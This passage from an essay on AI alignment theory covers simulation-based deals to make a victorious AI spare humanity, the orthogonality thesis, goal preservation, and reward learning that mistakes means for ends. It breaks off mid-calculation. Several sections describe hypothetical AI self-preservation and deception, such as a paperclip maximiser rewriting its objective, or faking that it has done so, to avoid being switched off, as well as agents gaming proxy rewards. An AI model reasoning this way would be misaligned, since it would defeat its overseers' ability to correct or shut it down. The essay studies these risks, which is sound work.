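This kind of deal needs trust on both sides, and an AI that later became strong enough to ignore its promise might do so. Matolcsi tries to avoid this problem with a deal that the AI could never be sure it was strong enough to ignore. The proposal assumes that some civilisation like ours builds an AI that shares its values, and that the civilisation goes on to control many galaxies. The civilisation could then run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an AI takes over inside one of them, the simulators watch what it does. If it leaves the people free and permanently changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, it gets at most a computer to run on.

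An AI that takes over the real world then has to wonder whether it is in one of these simulations. Let p be the probability that it is. Sparing people costs the AI one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is simulated, so a paperclip maximiser should spare them when

10p > 1 − p

which is true whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi expects p to be much higher, since one successful civilisation could run many simulations. The AI has to change its code early, before it becomes clever enough to tell a simulation from reality, and the simulators count any attempt to find out as a breach of the terms. Afterwards it can take the rest of the universe if it likes.

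An AI with a modest goal would have even more reason to cooperate, because it would have little use for an extra planet and would lose almost nothing by sparing the Earth. If its only goal were survival, for example, the simulators could give it a 50% chance of survival for sparing people and at most 25% for harming them. They could guarantee its survival if it handed over power to a successor that shared human values.

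Soares has raised several objections to ideas of this kind, and Matolcsi replies to them. One is that success may be so unlikely that there are hardly any winners to help the losers. If success required 75 coin tosses to all come up heads, its probability would be about one in 38 billion trillion, and the winners might not have the resources to secure even one star for everyone else. Matolcsi answers that the relevant chance is the chance of success across civilisations roughly like ours, including those that took a better path two hundred years ago. If that chance is low but not astronomically low, the winners can compensate by running more simulations and offering larger rewards.

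Soares also doubts that the winners would know what to offer, since one AI's goal might be to make paperclips and another's to make giant gold obelisks. This is less of a problem with simulations, because the simulators can see the AI's goal and let it use the planets to pursue that goal, within moral limits. The simulators might still have better uses for the planets. Matolcsi agrees that someone who only wanted to maximise total happiness would reject the deal, because it gives up several planets to save one. But the plan needs only a few people who are willing to give up planets, and Matolcsi intends to be one of them.

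The objection that does most damage is that there could be many kinds of simulator. Soares sees no particular reason to expect the ones who reward kindness to humans to outbid the rest. Suppose the AI gives a 15% chance to simulators who would pay it ten planets for sparing people, and a 10% chance to others who would pay it ten planets for stripping the Earth. The expected gain from sparing people is then

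0.15 × 10 − 0.10 × 10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 planets

so the AI strips the Earth. Without the second group, the same 15% would have been enough to save it. Philosophers make a similar objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is so large, by pointing out that a different god might punish the same belief.

Matolcsi replies that the descendants of people are an unusually obvious guess about who would simulate people on the verge of building advanced AI. That is plausible, and his essay makes it slightly more plausible, since an AI could read the essay as evidence that some humans want to carry out the plan. But the AI would have to take the argument seriously, and Matolcsi admits that it might prefer a real planet to a reward from simulators it has never seen. It might also use terrible weapons to win power quickly, accepting that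 each person it killed would reduce its reward.

If the deal worked, it would also protect the forest from the machine, because the trees are on the planet the machine had agreed to leave alone. The villagers would then decide whether to cut them down.

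## Whether it would value conscious experience

A machine could keep a promise to spare the villagers without caring what their lives were like. If the agreement mentioned only survival, keeping them fed and healthy in a dreamless sleep would satisfy it. Another machine could let them die and run software that enjoyed music and company as much as they had. A machine could also protect human happiness without feeling anything itself, if its objective rewarded happiness. Even rich experiences of its own would not necessarily make it care what anyone else felt.

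Conscious experience is what it is like to taste a strawberry or have a toothache. The paperclip objective does not mention it, so the machine could value experience only as a means to making paperclips, unless thinking clearly enough somehow gave it a new goal.

### Whether experience is useful

Pain makes people pull their hands away from fire, which may be why it evolved. But a factory robot with a heat sensor also pulls its arm out of the furnace, presumably without feeling pain. An optimiser would need a way to avoid damage, and it would use pain only if nothing else worked as well.

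Suppose the paperclip maximiser has scanned the brain of a villager who is very good at spotting flawed wire, and runs a thousand conscious copies as inspectors. The copies like to sing. Singing for one hour in every 24 increases the amount of wire they inspect only if it makes them more than about 4.3% faster in the other 23. The machine would therefore schedule the singing if it made them 6% faster, but forbid it if the gain were only 3%. Either way, the machine would do better with an inspector that worked as fast and never needed to sing, so it might end up running only the part of the villager's brain that spots flaws.

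Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that competition could have the same result with no single optimiser in charge. In one scenario, people copy their minds into computers, and engineers learn to separate individual skills into modules that anyone can rent. The copied minds first rent modules for arithmetic, then for language, and then for decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient and gradually lose ground. The resulting society is rich and technically brilliant but may contain no conscious beings. Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, but he would consider this outcome a catastrophe because nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth.

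In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except drab, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. Humour, dancing, friendship and sport disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

Minds that enjoy their lives could run out of resources and die out, or they could survive but control an ever smaller share of the world. Suppose they start with half of all wealth and increase it by 9% a year, while their joyless rivals manage 10%. After a century they are over 5,000 times as rich as they were, but their share has fallen to 29%. After five centuries it would be about 1%. Bostrom counts this shrinking share as a disaster too, because the rivals use up resources that could have gone to better lives.

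Sotala makes a similar argument in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), citing an experiment in which strands of RNA shed whatever they no longer needed and outcompeted the originals. Sotala argues that as technology removes the constraints that shaped human minds, people will be tempted to shed parts of themselves in the same way.

Bostrom doubts that play and consciousness would survive as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail signals fitness because only a fit bird can maintain one, and a witty poem may similarly show that its author has a good brain. But much display in nature serves sexual selection, and copied minds need not reproduce sexually. They could also hire auditors to inspect one another directly, much as lenders today look at bank statements rather than Rolex watches. And some display is worthless in itself, such as ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroyed their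 own property.

Bostrom does not predict either scenario. He wants to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good. He allows that bundles of skills about the size of a human mind might be the most efficient, if a mathematics module has to fit the language module it works with. But human minds may be a good design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts or send large amounts of data to one another.

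His remedy is what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could tax the outsourcing of thought and subsidise minds that enjoy life, without a rival overtaking it. A paperclip maximiser that had defeated everyone else would also be a singleton. It could let its inspectors sing without falling behind a rival, but its objective would give it no reason to. Ending competition therefore protects conscious experience only if the singleton values it.

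### Experience as a by-product

An efficient machine may be unable to get rid of conscious experience. Many philosophers are functionalists, who hold that a system's mental states depend on what it does, not on what it is made of. If the processing that makes a mind good at planning also makes it conscious, then any machine capable of planning on a vast scale would have experiences, whether or not they helped it achieve its objective. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, finds it plausible that an AI capable of destroying the world would have to be conscious, and that it might develop pleasure for the same reasons humans did. He adds that this depends on disputed views about consciousness.

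The philosopher David Pearce defends a conjecture with the opposite implication, that digital computers can never be more than trivially sentient. He himself calls it "bizarre". If he is right, the thousand singing inspectors feel nothing, and a machine that replaced every living brain with digital hardware would end conscious experience.

Functionalism is compatible with Bostrom's scenarios. It implies that a machine organised like a human brain would be conscious, but not that the most efficient organisation resembles a human brain's. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person and is probably not conscious. To guarantee that an optimiser would have experiences, one would have to show that no unconscious system could plan as well as a conscious one, and nobody has shown this.

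Even then, the machine would have no preference about the kind of experience it produced. If frightened inspectors found 1% more flaws than contented ones and used no more energy, it would run frightened ones.

### Predicting people without feeling with them

The villagers' feelings affect what they do, so a machine that has to deal with the villagers needs to understand how they feel. People often come to care about others by imagining what they feel, and one might expect a machine to do the same.

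Yudkowsky's *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) separates empathy, which he treats as a method of prediction, from sympathy, which is being pleased or hurt by what somebody else feels. A brain is too complicated to work out from scratch, as one might work out a car, but people can make their own similar brains behave like someone else's and see what happens. Yudkowsky connects this with mirror neurons, which are active both when a monkey does something and when it watches another do the same.

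Sympathy goes further, because someone who winces when a friend winces has a reason to help. Yudkowsky suggests that it began with parents and children and spread to allies. A creature that smiles when its friends smile will help them in many different situations. Evolution could instead have produced a separate urge for each favour, and vampire bats do donate blood to one another. But the brain already copied other people's states to predict them, so sympathy required only a small change.

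An optimiser would not have to take that step. A computer can reassign its resources in a moment, whereas a human brain cannot use its visual areas for hearing in the dark. The optimiser can build a separate model of a villager, with whatever algorithms suit the purpose, without changing its own goals. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser sees people as machines with buttons, and might smile at them if that led to more paperclips.

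One commenter objected to Yudkowsky's contrast between maximising expected utility and feeling happy, arguing that happiness in living things steers behaviour towards what evolution favours, so it plays much the same role as a utility function. That may be right, but a machine with something like happiness could still be happy only about paperclips. To care about the villagers' feelings, it would need a further link between those feelings and its own, and the paperclip objective gives it no reason to build one.

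This argument holds even if the story about mirror neurons is wrong, as long as there is some other way to predict people. An early machine might not have one. If its designers had trained it on human behaviour, it might predict a villager's grief with processes that resembled grief. A very detailed model of a villager might also be conscious, especially if functionalism is true. The machine would then create experience each time it made a prediction, and could end that experience by closing the program.

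### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine's objective stays the same, but some philosophers think that a mind able to understand suffering fully would see that it is bad and change its aims. The best-known illustration, in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who plans carefully for all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. On any other day, he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He knows how much the agony will hurt, that he will be the one to feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar.

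Parfit thinks the man is irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse of two pains. That verdict doesn't follow if being rational only means choosing suitable means to one's ends. Nor does it follow if being rational means having the desires one would have after learning the facts and thinking clearly, because the man already knows the facts and may be thinking clearly. Parfit concludes that some desires are irrational in themselves.

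The philosopher Sharon Street has defended Parfit's man. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports one version of her argument, in which he feels detached from pain on Tuesdays, like a monk walking on hot coals, and so does not really suffer. Chappell proposes a test. The man can choose moderate suffering on Wednesday, or intense suffering on Tuesday while someone tricks him into believing it is Wednesday, so that the detachment never starts. If he chooses Wednesday, he cared about suffering all along, and if he chooses Tuesday, he still looks irrational. The test seems to isolate what is strange about him, but the verdict that he is irrational still rests on intuition.

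Bentham's Bulldog argues that an AI vastly cleverer than any human would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, just as it would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is.

Parfit's argument is harder to extend to a paperclip maximiser than it looks. His man already cares about his own pain on six days of the week, so he can be criticised for inconsistency. A paperclip maximiser never cares about pain, so the same criticism doesn't apply. Parfit's other clear examples also involve an arbitrary line, such as a man who cares greatly about people less than a mile from his home and very little about anyone further away. Parfit writes only that having no concern for others at all "may not be irrational", though it is deplorable. He leaves open whether reason requires people to care about one another's needs.

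He does say it is irrational to want something that is in no way worth wanting, which might apply to wanting paperclips. But he also approves of a whim imagined by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, the wish for parsley on the moon.

Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction and planning, which avoids the dispute over whether goals can be irrational. Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, for example at finding the best surgeon available on a Tuesday. The orthogonality thesis would therefore hold even if most possible goals were irrational in some richer sense.

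### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) challenge that definition in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They argue that the usual case for catastrophic risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two different senses. The premise that a superintelligent AI is possible and would escape human control refers to general intelligence, which is human intelligence to a greater degree and includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

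A chess program becomes dangerous only once it can reason about the world beyond the board and notice that it depends on electricity and that people could turn it off. Müller and Cannon ask why its thoughts should stop there. They list thoughts that an imaginary Go-playing superintelligence is supposed to have, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off, and others that it supposedly never reaches, such as that some things are more important than winning at Go. The division seems arbitrary to them.

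The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the machine could consider every thought on both lists. But its present goal would be its only standard for judging whether one goal is better than another. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would judge each goal by how many paperclips it led to, and its present goal would usually lead to more.

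Greater intelligence can also make a machine less likely to accept a false claim. The claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go and the number of wins stays the same. If the phrase means more suffering and less pleasure, the machine can agree with the claim and carry on, because it does not care about suffering.

This answers the charge of arbitrariness well. The Go program takes electricity into account because electricity affects whether it wins, and it has no comparable reason to consider whether winning matters. Häggström admits, however, that his reply is partly circular. It assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable goal of this kind, which his opponents deny. Defining an optimiser as an agent that always maximises its objective is circular in the same way. The definition settles what an optimiser would do,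 but not whether a mind could become extremely capable and still be an optimiser.

### What each side has to assume

Häggström names three philosophical claims that would all have to be true for the machine to change its goal through reason. A fourth claim would also have to be true for that change to favour conscious experience.

| Claim | What it says | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Some things are good or bad whatever anyone happens to want | There are no such facts |
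| Cognitivism, in Häggström's sense | Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them | Skill at prediction does not reveal them |
| Internalism | An agent that knows them acts on them | Knowing them leaves some agents unmoved |
| Value of experience | Pleasure is among the good things and suffering among the bad | Something else matters more |

Followers of Hume reject the third claim because they deny that knowledge can motivate anyone without a desire. An anthropologist can learn which foods a religion forbids and go on eating them. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn everything people have written about suffering and use it to predict their behaviour.

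But defenders of the orthogonality thesis need only one of the first three claims to be false. Bostrom points out, for instance, that a mind could be extremely intelligent without forming the beliefs that are supposed to motivate it. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim, that "moral internalism is false", in a summary quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016).

Even if internalism is true, it may not follow that the maximiser would value conscious experience. Dung (2024) argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that people who appeal to internalism here misunderstand what it implies. In one common version, someone who is not at all moved has not made a genuine moral judgement. The maximiser might then never make one, no matter how accurately it could predict the judgements of others.

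Bentham's Bulldog defends the second claim by comparing morality with mathematics, arguing that a machine that took over the world would need to know calculus, and that if it can grasp abstract truths of that kind, it should be able to grasp moral ones. But errors in calculus would reduce the number of paperclips the machine made, which would give it a reason to correct them, while overlooking the badness of suffering would not. A commenter on the post compared beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each perfectly coherent, and argued that reasoning leads a thinker towards the nearest centre, which need not be the true one. Bentham's Bulldog answered that thinkers can also grasp new truths directly through reasoning, and this may be where the two sides differ most.

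He puts the probability of moral realism at about 85% and of the orthogonality thesis at about 50%. If the thesis can be false only when realism is true, he must put the probability that it is false, given realism, at about 59% (0.5 ÷ 0.85). That seems high, since Parfit, whose example he relies on, would not call indifference to others irrational.

Some evidence from humans suggests that learning can improve people's values. Bentham's Bulldog quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that most of the best German scientists of the 1930s despised Nazism. Another commenter suggested that people who can vividly imagine being enslaved are less likely to support slavery. But learning has this effect on people who already have some sympathy, and the maximiser has none.

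A paperclip maximiser might try pleasure and discover that it is good. Bentham's Bulldog expects the maximiser to be curious enough to try it, just as humans would be curious about a new experience that many wise aliens recommended. But if the maximiser predicted that trying pleasure once would make it give up paperclips, it would have a strong reason to refuse, since giving them up would leave the world with fewer paperclips.

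Even if the machine came to value conscious experience, the villagers might be no safer. Häggström cites a possibility from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter. A machine that followed it would turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human brains are a poor arrangement for this, so the machine would take them apart. Bostrom suggested that if people could choose the machine's values, they might let it convert everything except the Milky Way, which would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. They would have to write that exception into the objective, because a machine that maximised pleasure would convert the Milky Way too.

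## When means become ends

People value many things that no one set as objectives for them, and they first wanted some of those things only as a means to something else. If a paperclip maximiser could change in the same way, it might preserve a forest that it first kept only for clean air, even after an air filter could do the same job.

### Money, the sea and sugar

John Stuart Mill described this change in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so he had to explain why some people seem to want virtue for its own sake. He compared virtue to money, which people want at first only for what it buys. As they come to associate money with the pleasures it brings, many want to have it more than to spend it, and this desire can keep growing while their interest in the things it buys fades. By then, Mill thought, having money has become part of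 their happiness. He believed that people come to love power, fame and virtue in the same way. He wanted society to encourage the love of virtue but limit the love of money, which he thought often makes people harmful to others.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport made the broader claim that adult motives can become independent of the needs they grew out of. A sailor may first love the sea because it provides a living, and still long for it years later when he is a rich banker who no longer needs it. A good craftsman goes on doing careful work even when neither income nor praise depends on it. Allport compared such motives to a tree that grew from a seed but no longer gets nourishment from it.

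The sailor may have enjoyed the company and the danger all along, in which case his longing as a banker serves an end he already had. Many people spend forty years in a job without coming to love it, so repetition isn't enough to turn a means into an end. Allport's examples make it plausible that the change happens, but they don't show when to expect it.

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) describes a similar process in evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but no human had an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the twentieth century. An animal that doesn't know about genes can't reason that it should eat to spread them. Selection instead produced animals that want food, sex, status and friends directly, because those wants led to more descendants in the conditions of the time. People now eat ice cream and use contraception, and feel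 no urge to bring their wants back in line with genetic fitness. Yudkowsky calls the result a thousand shards of desire, and counts the taste for novelty among them.

Mill describes a person who first wants money as a means and later wants it as an end. In Yudkowsky's account, no one's wants change in this way, because a child who likes sugar never wanted to spread its genes. Sugar was a means only in the sense that liking it helped those genes to spread.

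### Why an ideal optimiser would prevent it

An ideal optimiser would not come to value a means for its own sake, as Mill's miser values money, because it works out the worth of every means from its current beliefs. Once the air filter removes the reason for keeping the forest, the optimiser no longer values the forest. It could still gain a new end by rewriting its own objective, if it can, but it would normally have no reason to.

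Let U be its present objective and π the best plan according to U. Let U′ be a new objective that also rewards standing trees, and π′ the plan that an agent with U′ would choose. Since π is the best plan according to U,

U(π) ≥ U(π′)

With the air filter available, the present machine would clear the trees and make 119 million clips. A machine that valued the trees highly would keep them and make 100 million. If both objectives led to the same plan, the machine would make the same number of clips either way. Switching to the new objective therefore can't increase the number of paperclips. This is why Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals includes keeping one's goals. People reason similarly when they refuse a drug because they expect it to change what they want.

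### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish taking suitable means to an end from choosing ends for good reasons, and note that arguments like Bostrom's rely only on the first. An agent is instrumentally irrational only if it has a goal and fails to take a means that the goal requires. An agent that has given up a goal no longer has it, so failing to pursue that goal is not instrumentally irrational.

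A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and does not press it. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, and it stays half painted. If Southan and colleagues are right, Marian never neglects a goal while she has it.

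The critic thinks there is such a moment, when Marian decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she is choosing something that will prevent it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the failure comes only after the goal has gone, so Marian never fails to achieve a goal while she still has it. The critic replies that Marian's mistake is to skip a necessary means, which she does on the first day.

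Another participant put the disagreement into symbols. Let Vₜ(s) be the value of a state s according to the goals the agent has at time t, with time 0 as the present. An agent could try to maximise either of these sums over all future times:

Σ V₀(sₜ) or Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

An agent that judges the whole future by its present goals protects those goals. If it instead judges each moment by whatever goals it has at that moment, it has no reason to protect its present goals, and it has a reason to replace them immediately with something very easy to satisfy, such as wanting the sky to be up.

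An optimiser, as defined here, maximises the first sum. The paperclip objective ranks whole courses of events, and a course in which the machine stops pursuing it after a year contains fewer paperclips, so the critic is right about optimisers. Southan and colleagues show that the result depends on what it means to have a goal, and that an agent could have goals in a weaker sense without tending to protect them. Southan grants in the discussion that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and denies only that giving it up is irrational. He also accepts that there may be other reasons to expect AI systems to keep their goals.

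### When changing an objective serves it

The inequality U(π) ≥ U(π′) assumes that other agents respond only to what the machine does. If they can also see its objective, changing that objective might produce more paperclips than keeping it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine programmers who become afraid of their paperclip maximiser and consider switching it off. The machine could promise to look after them, but they know it would break that promise once they were no longer a threat. So it rewrites its objective to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires.

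Suppose that if the optimiser keeps its objective, the programmers will switch it off with probability 0.9, but it will make 1,000 million clips if it survives. If it rewrites its objective, it will survive and spend half its resources on clips.

EU(keep the objective) = 0.1 × 1,000 million = 100 million

EU(rewrite it) = 500 million

The machine rewrites its objective, even though it still judges by paperclips alone when it decides to do so. Faking the change would be even better by that measure if the machine had more than a 50% chance of getting away with it.

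Miller and colleagues conclude that an agent will usually want to change its objective only if three conditions hold. The change must look better by the old objective, the agent must care how others treat it, and the others must be able to see at least part of its objective. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it would keep its objective unchanged. One with a few strong rivals would make some changes, and one among thousands of equals, all struggling to survive, might keep almost none of its original objective.

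The new values don't have to be kind. A machine might come to value revenge because this deters attackers, or become strongly averse to giving in to blackmail. More strangely, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, increasing the total number of paperclips as its old objective required.

A series of changes to an agent's objective can also lead to a result the original agent would have strongly opposed. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts an objective that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a third, powerful agent whose objective favours thumbtacks and penalises paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that objective. They calculate that peace would produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for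 having no paperclips, so they agree. Each change was reasonable by the objective they held at the time, but the former paperclip maximiser now has an objective that penalises paperclips. It could have guarded against this by ruling out in advance any later change that was worse by its original objective, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

For the villagers, a real change of objective would be much better than trade. Trade protects them only while the machine gains more from trading with them than from robbing them, whereas a machine that has come to value their welfare goes on valuing it after it becomes strong enough to rob them. But they would have to get the change while they could still demand it, and they would need a way to check that it was real. The owls can't demand anything, so they would benefit only if somebody with bargaining power cared about them.

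### Subgoals that outlive their reasons

Real agents, unlike ideal optimisers, can't trace every decision back to their ends. Suppose it takes computing time worth 1,000 clips for the machine to work out how one decision about the trees affects paperclips. Following a stored rule, "protect the trees", takes almost no time. If the rule is wrong in one decision out of 10,000, and following it then loses a million clips, the machine loses an average of 100 clips per decision, so it does better to follow the rule without checking.

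Even with this rule, the trees are still a means. A machine that had recorded why it had the rule would delete the rule on learning about the air filter. The rule becomes something like a terminal value only if the machine keeps following it after the reason no longer applies, perhaps because it lost the record or because too many other rules now depend on this one.

A trained system may never have had the note that trees were only a means. Training adjusts a system to make it score higher. If every factory in the training examples needed its trees, a system that wanted trees for their own sake would behave just like one that wanted them for the sake of paperclips. The two would get the same score, so training would not favour one over the other. Their behaviour would differ only when somebody installed a filter that made the trees unnecessary. Selection produced a taste for sugar in a similar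 way, and the system would not have to change its goal for this to happen.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that the division into terminal and instrumental goals fits such minds at all, and draws an analogy with genetics. No gene is really terminal, but some, such as those that plants need to make chlorophyll, are so important that they hardly ever change. They came early and later genes came to depend on them, so it is hard to replace them without breaking everything else. One could still call them terminal and say that all the other genes exist to pass them on. That description would even predict much of what happens, since later genes do tend to evolve in ways that help the chlorophyll genes spread.

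Ngo thinks human values grow this way. A child starts with a few values and finds strategies that serve them, and those strategies become entrenched and give rise to further strategies. It then matters which goals have power over others and how easily each can be replaced. Ngo welcomes the result because new goals can satisfy the old ones while going far beyond them, just as a large, complicated organism does more than preserve its oldest genes.

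In reply, another participant compared goals to the staff of a growing organisation. The founders hire people to help them, those people hire more people, and eventually the staff push the founders around. Organisations may well usually develop this way, but founders who could press a button that kept everyone working for the original purpose, with no drawbacks, would surely press it. The reply seems right about an agent that has such a button, as an ideal optimiser does by definition. Ngo's picture may still be right about every agent that anyone actually builds. Häggström, in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, also takes the messiness of human motivation as a challenge to the usual theory of AI goals, although he finds none of the challenges he considers close to conclusive.

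### A machine that stops at the means

A means can also turn into an end when one agent learns its objective from another. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she likes them will keep cooking them when she would prefer a healthier ice cream.

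Marklund and colleagues show how much damage this mistake can do in a world with three states: a common state, a means and an end. At each step the agent can stay or move, but it always leaves the end after one step. The true reward at the end, M, is set to 20, and an attempt to move from the common state to the means succeeds one time in 50. The proxy reward is correct everywhere except at the means, where it is 1 instead of −1.

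| State | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step | What happens if the agent moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | Reaches the means with probability 1/50, otherwise stays |
| Means | −1 | 1 | Reaches the end |
| End | 20 | 20 | Returns to the common state |

If the agent always moves, each round trip takes 52 steps on average, with 50 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. The agent earns a true reward of 19 and a proxy reward of 21 per trip.

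| Plan | True average per step | Proxy average per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Wait in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the means and stay there | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy therefore goes to the means and stays there forever. Its average true reward is −1, the worst that any plan can achieve. The proxy reward is still 20 times as high at the end as at the means, but the agent can collect the reward at the means on every step and the reward at the end only once every 52 steps. Any proxy reward above about 0.39 at the means would keep it there. If attempts to leave the common state succeeded one time in ten, a round trip would take only 12 steps and give an average proxy reward of 1.75, so the agent would keep moving.

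Their first theorem generalises this. The value of a state, V, is the future reward that the agent can expect from there, compared with the long-run average. A proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and starting point, it equals

(1 − β) × r + β × V

where r is the true reward. However small β is, as long as it stays above some fixed positive level, the agent ends up with a true average of −1 once M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. With the numbers above, a β of about 7% is sufficient.

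### How learning from choices produces the error

In a common method of training AI systems, people choose between short samples of behaviour and a program looks for a reward function that would explain their choices. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards within each sample. But people may also choose for later benefits, as when someone picks vegetables for the sake of their health next year. Marklund and colleagues model a person who also considers the value of the state in which each sample ends.

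Suppose each choice is between two single steps from the same starting state, one leading to s and the other to s′. The person then chooses s with probability

σ(V(s) − V(s′)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

while the program assumes that the probability is σ(r̂(s) − r̂(s′)), where r̂ is the reward function it is trying to find. It can match the person's choices only by making the differences in r̂ equal the differences in V. According to their second theorem, if the program sees unlimited choices of this kind, and the choices link all the states together, it learns V plus a constant. It has then taken all of the value for reward.

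In the three-state example, the means has a value 18.3 higher than the common state, and the end 19.6 higher. A person at the means would go on to the end about 80% of the time, so the program learns that the end is better by only about 1.4. An agent trained on this reward gets 18.3 a step for staying at the means, compared with an average of 0.73 for making round trips. The true average is again −1 by their third theorem, which holds for any M above a threshold of only about 1.02 here. The person in this model predicts the future perfectly, so the error comes entirely from how the program interprets the choices. With longer samples, the program learns a mixture of reward and value, which can be just as harmful.

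The theorems about a true average of −1 cover only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. They expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely revisit the best states but can easily linger in unrewarding ones that lead to them. Something like this happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must use a ladder on the way to a key, and an agent with a learned reward function stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In a 1998 experiment with a hand-written reward, an agent steering a bicycle got rewards for moving closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles.

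Designers can reward progress safely if they know which states are means. A method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999 effectively gives the agent a bonus for reaching a useful state and takes it back when the agent leaves. The agent then gains nothing extra by circling or by waiting on the ladder. But a program that learns only from choices isn't told which states are means, and Marklund and colleagues think that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult.

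### What an agent's history leaves it with

The same error could save a forest. Suppose the factory's designers train the machine on their own choices, and they always choose scenes with standing trees because the trees keep out dust. The machine might learn to value trees for their own sake. When the air filter arrives, the machine would still keep the trees if it valued them at more than 19 million clips.

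But suppose roots kept breaking the pipes at the designers' previous factory, so they always chose bare ground. The machine might then acquire clearing trees as a goal, and would fell a forest even if it was in nobody's way. This would be worse for the owls than indifference. Or the training scenes might all have shown trees from above, and the machine might acquire the goal of a green hillside, which it could achieve more easily with paint. The process favours whatever was useful, or looked useful, while the agent was acquiring its values, whether that was living forests, bare ground or green paint.

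Humans acquired a love of friends, play and music from a history in which many useful things were also pleasant to live with. A machine that learned from people might pick up some of those values, since people's choices often reflect them, but it would also learn to value people's tools and chores. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands repeatedly. Human therapists start by asking such a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for increasingly long periods, until the patient no longer needs therapy. An AI that learned from therapists' choices might come to value the one-minute exercise for its own sake. It would then have a reason to keep the patient in therapy and prevent recovery.

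## Optimisers told to disturb little, and agents that do not maximise

Designers who don't want the owls' survival to depend on how a machine was trained could tell it to disturb the world as little as possible. This instruction covers owls, forests and everything else without listing them, so the argument that an optimiser uses up whatever its objective leaves out does not apply directly. However, the designers still have to define what counts as a disturbance.

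### Penalising side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare two tasks. One robot has to cross a room as quickly as possible, and there is a vase on the shortest path. Another has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Each would do something irreversible by default, but only the first can do its job without it. A ban on irreversible acts would save the vase and rule out the omelette, so Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward at each step instead:

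reward − β × d(present state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state to compare with, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(present; s), 0), summing over all N possible states s

where R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. Then d is the share of possible states that the agent has put out of reach.

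Suppose the room has 20 squares and the vase stands on one of them. While the vase is whole, the robot can be on any of the other 19 squares, and once it is broken, on any of the 20. That makes 39 states. Breaking the vase puts the 19 states with a whole vase out of reach for good, so d is 19/39, or about 0.49. Let reaching the door be worth 1 and each step cost 0.05. The shortest path takes five steps and the way round takes seven. If β is 1 and the robot pays the penalty once,

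through the vase: 1 − 0.25 − 0.49 = 0.26

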